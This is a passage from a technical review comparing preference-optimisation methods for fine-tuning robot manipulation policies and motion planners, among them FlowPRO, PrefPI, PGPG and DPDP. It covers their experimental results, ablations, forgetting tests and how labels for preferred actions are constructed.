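The two trajectories soon separate, and later states have only one recorded action. FlowPRO constructs the missing winner for each state on the failed trajectory. It finds the point on the corrected trajectory where the arm's position, orientation and gripper opening are most similar to those in that state. It then generates a one-second chunk of 50 actions. The first 35 follow a smooth curve onto the corrected trajectory, and the last 15 stay on that trajectory. The loser is what the robot did next. For states on the corrected trajectory and in the original demonstrations, the winner and loser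 are identical, so the contrast cancels.

In every real contrast in the training data, the preferred movement is therefore one that no person performed. Wu and colleagues argue that these artificial movements should be safe because they are short and because the method builds none from the last second before the interruption, when a collision is most likely. The researchers also observed no failures that they could attribute to interpolation. But the search for the nearest point compares only the arms, not the objects. If the failed attempt had already knocked a container aside, the constructed movement would lead the gripper to where the container used to be.

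Wu and colleagues repeated the process three times, each time collecting mistakes made by the latest policy. In the first round, 80% of each training batch came from the new pairs and 20% from the original demonstrations. In later rounds, 70% came from the new pairs, 15% from earlier pairs and 15% from the demonstrations. These proportions give a few dozen corrections far more influence than they would have if added to hundreds of demonstrations.

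### Three rounds on four tasks

All four tasks need both arms. In packaging, the robot inserts two cosmetic containers into a holder. In capping, it picks up a pen and a cap and joins them in mid-air. In the USB task, one arm holds a power strip while the other plugs in a lamp, with less than a millimetre of tolerance. The pencil-case task has six steps, including opening a zip, putting a pen inside and closing the zip.

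Each task had between 298 and 773 demonstrations, and the three rounds added 90 to 161 preference pairs. The comparison methods started from the same cloned policies and used the same collection procedure:

- DAgger adds the corrections to the demonstrations and retrains by cloning.
- DAgger-Buffered also clones, but mixes its batches in FlowPRO's proportions.
- PI0.6\* trains on both good and bad actions with a label that tells the model which is which. At run time the label is always "good".
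- TPO sums the implicit rewards over whole trajectories. It uses FlowPRO's own loss, so it is not a test of GRAPE's original loss.

The table shows success rates in percent after three rounds. The individual task columns show results for π0.5, and the last two columns are simple averages over the tasks.

| Method | Packaging | Capping | USB | Pencil case | Mean, π0.5 | Mean, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
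| DAgger | 86 | 86 | 82 | 85 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| DAgger-Buffered | 93 | 92 | 89 | 87 | 90.3 | 88.3 |
| PI0.6\* | 92 | 94 | 93 | 88 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| TPO | 95 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| FlowPRO | 99 | 99 | 95 | 93 | 96.5 | 95.5 |

FlowPRO had the highest success rate on every task with both base models. With π0.5, it completed the packaging task in 17 seconds on average, compared with 28 for DAgger-Buffered.

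DAgger-Buffered is the most informative comparison. It beats DAgger by about 5 points solely because of its batch proportions, which have nothing to do with preferences. With the same proportions, FlowPRO gains another 6 to 7 points, cutting failures by more than 60%. Comparing FlowPRO only with DAgger would have made the preference loss's contribution look nearly twice as large as it was. However, Wu and colleagues describe DAgger-Buffered as cloning the expert's corrections, while their formula takes the winner from every pair, which would include the constructed movements. If DAgger-Buffered received only the human corrections, some of FlowPRO's lead could come from the additional examples of recovery.

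The number of trials is also uncertain. According to the main text, each entry averages three training seeds with 100 rollouts each, but the appendix bases its significance tests on 100 rollouts per entry. Even with 100 rollouts per entry, FlowPRO's lead over each method is highly significant when all eight combinations of task and base model are pooled, although the lead on a single task often isn't.

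### Which part of the loss matters

The ablation is the best real-robot evidence so far about constraints. To save robot time, Wu and colleagues ran it only on packaging and for one round. They tested each policy from the usual starting positions and with the containers in places that the demonstrations never covered. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 trials each.

| Loss | Contrast | Proximal regulariser | Cloning winners | Usual positions | New positions |
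|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 13 | 5 |
| DPO with cloning | yes | no | yes | 87 | 70 |
| Proximal loss alone | yes | yes | no | 88 | 81 |
| Cloning alone | no | no | yes | 90 | 75 |
| Full loss | yes | yes | yes | 94 | 91 |

The proximal loss differs from DPO only in its regulariser, which raised success from 13% to 88%, and from 5% to 81% in new positions. The training curves show that likelihood displacement caused DPO's lower success. Under DPO, the winner's implicit reward fell to around −100 while its lead over the loser stayed positive. At FlowPRO's β of 3.5, this means the flow-matching error on the winner was about 57 higher than the reference's. DPO's loss included the reference policy throughout training, but this did not prevent the displacement.

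DPO was also at a disadvantage because it learned only from states on failed trajectories, since the demonstrations and corrected trajectories supply only pairs of identical actions. A larger β or earlier stopping might also have helped, but the ablation varies neither.

Cloning the winners also prevented the collapse, but adding DPO to cloning did not improve on cloning alone. Scores were 3 and 5 points lower, which is within the noise. The contrastive term helped only when combined with the regulariser. The full loss beat cloning alone by 16 points in new positions, about three standard errors, and by 4 points in the usual positions, which could be chance.

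Wu and colleagues attribute this advantage to the push away from failed actions. The table doesn't quite establish that, because it lacks a policy trained with cloning and the regulariser but no contrast. The regulariser alone might help in new positions by keeping the policy closer to its reference. The policy trained with the proximal loss alone did about as well as one trained by cloning. This suggests that the contrast does contribute, because the regulariser has no gradient at the start of training and only the contrast can move the policy then. How much the contrast adds to cloning with a regulariser is still unknown.

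### Do the models keep their other skills?

Xia and colleagues ran the most direct test of forgetting. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on changed versions of three simulated tasks, with an object in new positions, a different background or a different texture. The training data were 20 runs with interventions under the new conditions and 20 demonstrations of the original task. They then retested the policies on the original versions.

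| Method | Mean success on the original tasks |
|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 39.3% |
| DAgger | 30.7% |
| Sirius | 28.0% |
| DPO | 33.3% |
| TPO | 35.3% |
| KTO | 39.3% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 45.3% |

Policies cloned on the new data lost some of their old skill, while those trained with preference methods lost less or improved. With 150 trials per method, the difference between Action Preference Optimization and DAgger is about 2.6 standard errors. The smaller differences, including the apparent losses under DPO and TPO, could be chance. The result supports penalizing deviation from a reference policy to reduce forgetting, but the test covers only other versions of the same three tasks, and the training data included demonstrations of the original versions.

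The other studies tested less broadly. Xu and colleagues report success on the tasks they trained for. FlowPRO's tests with new positions show whether a policy still works when the container is moved, but not whether it can still do other tasks. CALVIN is broader, with 34 tasks and an unseen environment, but VISTA's training data covered the same kinds of task.

Any of these penalties could preserve only the skills that the reference policy still has. FlowPRO starts its preference rounds from a policy that has already cloned demonstrations of a single task for 60,000 steps. If π0.5 lost its ability to fold a towel during that stage, staying close to the reference won't bring it back. PreferenceFlow has the same limitation, because it freezes π0.5 only after cloning. Protecting the broader skills would require measuring the penalty against the original pretrained model, or keeping data from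 other tasks in the training batches from the start.

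## Can new data teach a constrained policy what its demonstrations lack?

New runs can teach a policy behaviour that its demonstrations lack, provided that the robot first produces a weaker version of it and a judge marks that version as better. Rho and colleagues used this approach to get a robot arm to lift a cube almost twice as high after three rounds. The usual constraints hinder such changes because they penalize unseen actions, whether good or bad. Automatic labels reduce the work of judging new runs, but a policy trained on them also learns their mistakes.

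### Common, rare and absent behaviour

How much a constraint hinders fine-tuning depends on how often the policy already does what people want. In a batch of 50 runs, a judge is almost certain to see behaviour that makes up half of all runs, has a 92% chance of seeing behaviour that makes up 5% of runs, and has a 0.005% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in a million runs.

If the wanted behaviour is common, training only has to shift probability between things the policy already does, so even a strict constraint does little harm. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their motion planner this way in *NeurRAFT*. On the hardest test set, only 63% of its single samples avoided a collision, but it solved 90% of the problems when it could choose among five samples for each possible arm posture at the goal. The planner could already generate good paths but gave them too little probability.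 Elaborate methods may be unnecessary in such cases. When Rho and colleagues started from policies that succeeded about half the time and labelled runs by success, repeatedly cloning the preferred runs worked as well as their own method.

A strong penalty can keep a rare behaviour rare, but a smaller β or a few rounds of new data can make it common. RoDiF did this with a policy that seldom went around one side of the obstacles.

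Behaviour missing from the data is harder to teach, because the preference pairs cannot include it and a penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps its probability near zero. A policy may also never produce a behaviour in its own runs even though the demonstrations contain it. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language-action model GR00T N1.7 on ten simulated tasks, using five demonstrations and 20 of the model's own runs per task. On one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, none of the 20 runs succeeded, and fine-tuning did not improve the success rate, which was 3.3% before and 1.3% after.

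### How PrefPI steers a policy out of its data

Rho and colleagues designed PrefPI, published in September 2026, to teach a policy behaviour that its demonstrations lack. In each round the current policy performs 30 to 50 runs. A user, or a script in the simulated tests, ranks the successful runs by some quality, such as height, and selects the top 40%. One network then learns two versions of the policy. The preferred version clones recently selected runs, and the general version clones all successful runs so far. An extra token in the written instruction determines which version the network uses.

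To act, the robot combines the velocities of the two versions at every flow step:

$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{pref}} - v_{\text{all}}), \qquad w = 5 .$$

This is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At $w=1$ the robot follows the preferred version, and at larger values it goes further in the same direction. Suppose successful runs lift the cube 15 cm on average and the selected runs 16 cm. If the two versions differ only by this shift, then at $w=5$ the next policy lifts it $15 + 5\times1 = 20$ cm on average, which may be higher than any run in the training data.

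The paper's theory does not explain this jump. It proves that stronger guidance cannot lower expected quality, but only for an idealised policy that multiplies each run's old probability by a power of its chance of being selected. Because that chance is at most 1, no run becomes more than about 3.2 times as likely as before when 16 of 40 runs are selected and $w=5$. A lift that happened once in a million runs would still be extremely rare. The jump must come from how the network generalises between and beyond its training runs.

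PrefPI has no KL penalty. Instead, the general version keeps older successful runs in its training data and excludes failed ones. This is a much weaker constraint than a cloning anchor. Guidance uses $v = 5v_{\text{pref}}-4v_{\text{all}}$, which pushes the robot away from the general version. The protection is indirect, because the network that generates the preferred behaviour must also reproduce all the other successful runs.

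Rho and colleagues tested PrefPI with π0.5 in simulation and on a real WidowX arm that normally picks up a cube and puts it on a plate. Without further training, the model never succeeded on the real arm, so they first trained it to imitate 100 demonstrations.

| Setting | Preference | Change | Runs judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | lift the cube higher | 10.7 to 19.8 cm | 150 |
| Real arm | finish sooner | 19.8 to 10.8 seconds | 150 |
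| Real arm | throw the cube farther | about 4.5 times as far | 30 per round |
| Simulation | lift a bowl higher | 65% higher | 320 |
| Simulation | push a plate farther | 106% farther | 200 |
| Simulation | finish sooner | 25% to 38% faster | 400 per task |

The throwing task shows the most striking change from the original behaviour. The initial policy barely threw the cube, so the 4.5-fold increase starts from a small base. The paper illustrates a long throw from round 14, after roughly 400 runs, with a towel on the table to soften the landing.

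On the real arm, success stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, it stayed above 90% in most early rounds, which produced about half of the total change, but pushing the change further lowered success by 20% to 30%. Gains can also level off. Three more rounds on the lifting task increased the height of the lifted cube only from 19.8 to 20.4 cm.

With equal numbers of labels on the simulated RoboMimic tasks, PrefPI changed behaviour more than DPO did for all three preferences. Repeatedly cloning the preferred runs had little effect on these tasks, so guidance matters when the preferred behaviour is absent from the demonstrations. The DPO baseline capped how much a higher error on the rejected example could improve its loss, which may have limited how far the policy moved. On the task that called for a detour while approaching an object, FDPP produced a larger detour and a higher success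 rate than PrefPI, whose success rate fell to about 30%.

The initial policy for that task had almost no variety. Its detours averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm, so the best runs hardly differed from the rest. To test whether the lack of variety mattered, Rho and colleagues trained two policies on 100 synthetic demonstrations each, with lifts centred on 15 cm. When the demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, PrefPI reached lifts of about 24 cm with over 85% success. When they ranged from 14 to 16 cm, it reached about 20 cm and success fell to roughly 50%. Moving a policy beyond its data therefore still depends on how varied those data are.

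### Where this conflicts with staying near the data

The argument for a constraint is that the comparisons contain no information about unseen actions, which is also why DPO's guarantees require such broad coverage. PrefPI obtains this information by letting the robot act and then judging the result. A policy that must learn from a fixed dataset can't do this, and Rho and colleagues' results don't suggest that the constraint could be dropped in that case.

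New runs are risky because the robot has to perform a bad new action before a judge can reject it. That is acceptable when the robot is handling a small cube or a towel, but less so when it is handling a full cup near the edge of a table. PrefPI's success filter keeps failures out of the training data but does not prevent them.

The two approaches also differ in what counts as a good outcome. Rho and colleagues present the fact that trajectories before and after training hardly overlap as a success. By the standard of distributional fidelity, the same result is a near-total loss of the original behaviour. If the user wants every lift to be higher, the old distribution has to change, and a constraint on speed, force or success rate would be more useful than one on distance from the data. If the user also needs the old behaviour in some situations, PrefPI does not guarantee that the policy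 will retain it.

### When the reference policy moves

New runs broaden the data because the policy reaches states that no demonstrator visited, often after small mistakes. But these runs contain only what the current policy can do, so each round adds a limited amount. After each round, some methods, such as FlowPRO and the DPO baseline of Rho and colleagues, use the updated policy as the reference for the next one.

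This replaces a limit on the total change with a limit on the change per round. If every round reaches the optimum for the same learned reward, then

$$\pi_n(a\mid s) \propto \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{n\,r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $n$ the number of rounds. The result is the same as one round with β divided by $n$.

The table shows this at β = 0.1 for two problems from earlier sections. In one, a good route that starts at 5% probability is worth 0.2 more than the alternative. In the other, a faulty reward gives 0.2 more for hitting the post than for anything else, although the original policy hits it only once in a million runs.

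| Rounds | Good route, fixed reference | Good route, moving reference | Hits the post, fixed reference | Hits the post, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 7 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 2 | 28% | 74% | 7 in a million | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 28% | 96% | 7 in a million | 403 in a million |
| 7 | 28% | practically 100% | 7 in a million | 55% |

A moving reference lets the good route become more likely than it was at the start, but it allows the same for the collision. The policy can also move far from the original even when the KL divergence in each round is small. If a policy's actions follow a Gaussian whose mean moves by 0.2 standard deviations per round, the KL divergence is only 0.02 each time. After ten rounds in the same direction, the mean has moved by two standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 2.0, which is 100 times the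 value for one round rather than ten times.

The calculation assumes that the reward never improves. Fresh labels can correct it, but only if the fault appears in the new runs. A fault that occurs in 1% of runs has a 39% chance of appearing in a batch of 50, and one that occurs in 0.01% of runs has a 0.5% chance. Relative preferences also lack a natural stopping point. If the ranking always favours the higher lift, each round pushes the policy to lift higher, even after the lift is high enough to clear the obstacle.

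A second penalty, for moving away from the original policy, would again limit the total change across rounds. In the ideal case, repeated rounds then converge to the policy that training with this penalty alone would produce, and the moving reference affects only how quickly they converge. Keeping the original demonstrations in every training batch has a similar but less exact effect.

### Labels from progress along a demonstration

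Luu and colleagues' rule of net progress, called Progress-Guided Preference Generation (PGPG), labels new runs by comparing their camera images with a few expert demonstrations. For step $t$ of a run and frame $j$ of a demonstration, a similarity $P_{t,j}$ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the two images match. The score then tracks whether the run has passed through the $J$ frames of the demonstration in the right order:

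$$C_{t,j}=\max\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}P_{t,j}\},\qquad g_t=C_{t,J-1}\,P_{t,J}.$$

The coverage $C_{t,j}$ is high only if the run has matched all frames up to $j$ in order, and it never falls afterward. The progress $g_t$ also requires the current image to resemble the end of the demonstration.

The rule compares differences in $g_t$ instead of sums because sums can favor an idle segment. Suppose an arm starts one segment at a progress of 0.1 and reaches 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the next three steps, while in another segment it stays at 0.8. The sums over those three steps are 1.2 and 2.4, so the idle segment would win. The differences between the end and the start are 0.5 and 0, so the active segment correctly wins.

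This correction had a large effect in the experiments. On Lift, a simulated cube-lifting task, success fell from 44% to 32% with labels from summed scores but rose to 97% with labels from differences. Across five RoboMimic tasks, success averaged 47% with summed scores and 75% with differences. These policies started at about 40% success, and fine-tuning used up to 120 demonstrations and 500 of the policy's own runs per task. On GR00T N1.7, PGPG raised mean success from 50.5% to 72.1%. Cloning the demonstrations and successful runs reached only 64.8%, even though it used the simulator to identify which runs had succeeded.

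The demonstrations mattered more than the number of new runs. On Square, a task of fitting a nut onto a rod, cutting the new runs from 500 to 125 lowered success from 72% to 66%. Removing the demonstrations from the training pairs, while still using them to compute the labels, lowered it to 51%. On Lift, removing them in the same way left the policy at 33% success, worse than before fine-tuning.

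PGPG compares each segment with several demonstrations and keeps the highest score, so a segment that passes on the left is not ranked lower merely because one demonstration passed on the right. On Square, this gave 72% success, compared with 53% when the scores were averaged. But the reference set consists of the shortest demonstrations. If passing on the left takes longer, the set may contain no examples of it, and training on the labels would lead the policy to abandon a valid route.

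Luu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may also give wrong scores on tasks in which the robot has to move back before it can advance, and that objects hidden from the camera can distort the score. Replacing their image encoder with a general vision-language encoder cut success on Square from 72% to 43%. A shortcut that skips the demonstrated steps would score poorly however well it worked. PGPG can therefore make demonstrated behaviour more reliable, but it is poorly suited to discovering new behaviour.

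### Labels from obstacle clearance

Tian and colleagues rank paths with a geometric rule that doesn't require comparing them to a demonstration. Their planner takes a point cloud from depth cameras and uses flow matching to generate eight arm positions, which it joins with a smooth curve to form a path. For each training problem, it generates several paths between the same start and goal. A simulator computes the smallest distance between the arm and any obstacle along each path, counting penetration as a negative distance. They label the path with the largest value as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, and discard pairs whose values differ by less than 1 cm.

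Each path is a single decision made for the same problem, so DPO's normalisers cancel, which they don't in most robot comparisons. The loss replaces likelihoods with flow-matching errors and adds a cloning loss on the expert demonstrations to keep the distribution from shifting.

In this loss, a larger β strengthens the preferences relative to the constraint, because the cloning loss has a fixed weight while the preference gradient starts out proportional to β. On the hardest test set, 62.5% of single samples avoided collisions at β = 0, which amounts to further cloning, compared with 76.9% at β = 100. Longer training on the demonstrations therefore cannot explain the gain. When the planner could choose among many candidates, success rose less, from 89.4% to 93.6%, because a good candidate was usually available already.

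The improvement carried over to a real Franka arm without further training. Across more than 500 planning problems, average success rose from 79.7% to 86.0% for the planner trained on one set of demonstrations and from 73.8% to 86.8% for the planner trained on the other. All of these β settings included the cloning loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much that loss contributed.

The labels compare paths only by clearance, so they would favour a long detour over a short, safe path that passes slightly closer to an obstacle. If there is more room to the right of the post, the right-hand path wins every left-right comparison that passes the 1 cm threshold, although both sides are safe. The cloning loss may preserve the other route, but success rates do not measure this. When every sample collides, the path with the shallowest collision wins, and training makes a failing path more likely.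 This may be a useful step towards a safe path, as in PrefPI's successive rounds, but Tian and colleagues generate their pairs only once, from the original planner.

### Labels from estimated value

*DPDP* obtains new actions without running the robot. Its planner generates the states the robot should pass through, and its executor chooses an action to reach the next state. The executor learns from recorded transitions, so it favours actions common in the data even if others lead to higher reward.

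To change this, the method fine-tunes the executor on pairs of actions sampled in recorded states. In each pair, the value-trained policy's action is the preferred one and the cloned policy's is the rejected one.

The labels are correct only on average. Suppose the winners, sampled from the value-trained policy, pass the post on the left 80% of the time, and the losers, sampled from the cloned policy, do so 50% of the time. Then the winner goes left and the loser right in 40% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 10%. Among pairs that take different sides, one in five therefore has the less valued route as its winner. The 4-to-1 ratio still contains the right information, since ideal DPO at β = 1 would multiply the executor's odds of going left by four.

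On AntMaze, a set of simulated navigation tasks, fine-tuning raised the planner's average score from 81.2 to 85.7. Nearly three quarters of this gain came from one of the four datasets, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8, and the other gains were within the noise. On locomotion, the average rose only from 83.4 to 84.3, still below the 88.8 that the value-trained policy scored alone. All reported runs used the cloning anchor, so its contribution is unknown here too.

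Where the two policies agree, their pairs cancel out on average, so the labels have an effect only where value training has changed the policy. An overestimated value would also do the most harm there. PrefPI would carry out an overrated action, such as a fast swerve around the post, and discard the run if it failed. *DPDP* has no runs during training that could expose the mistake, and the critic that caused it also supplies the labels.
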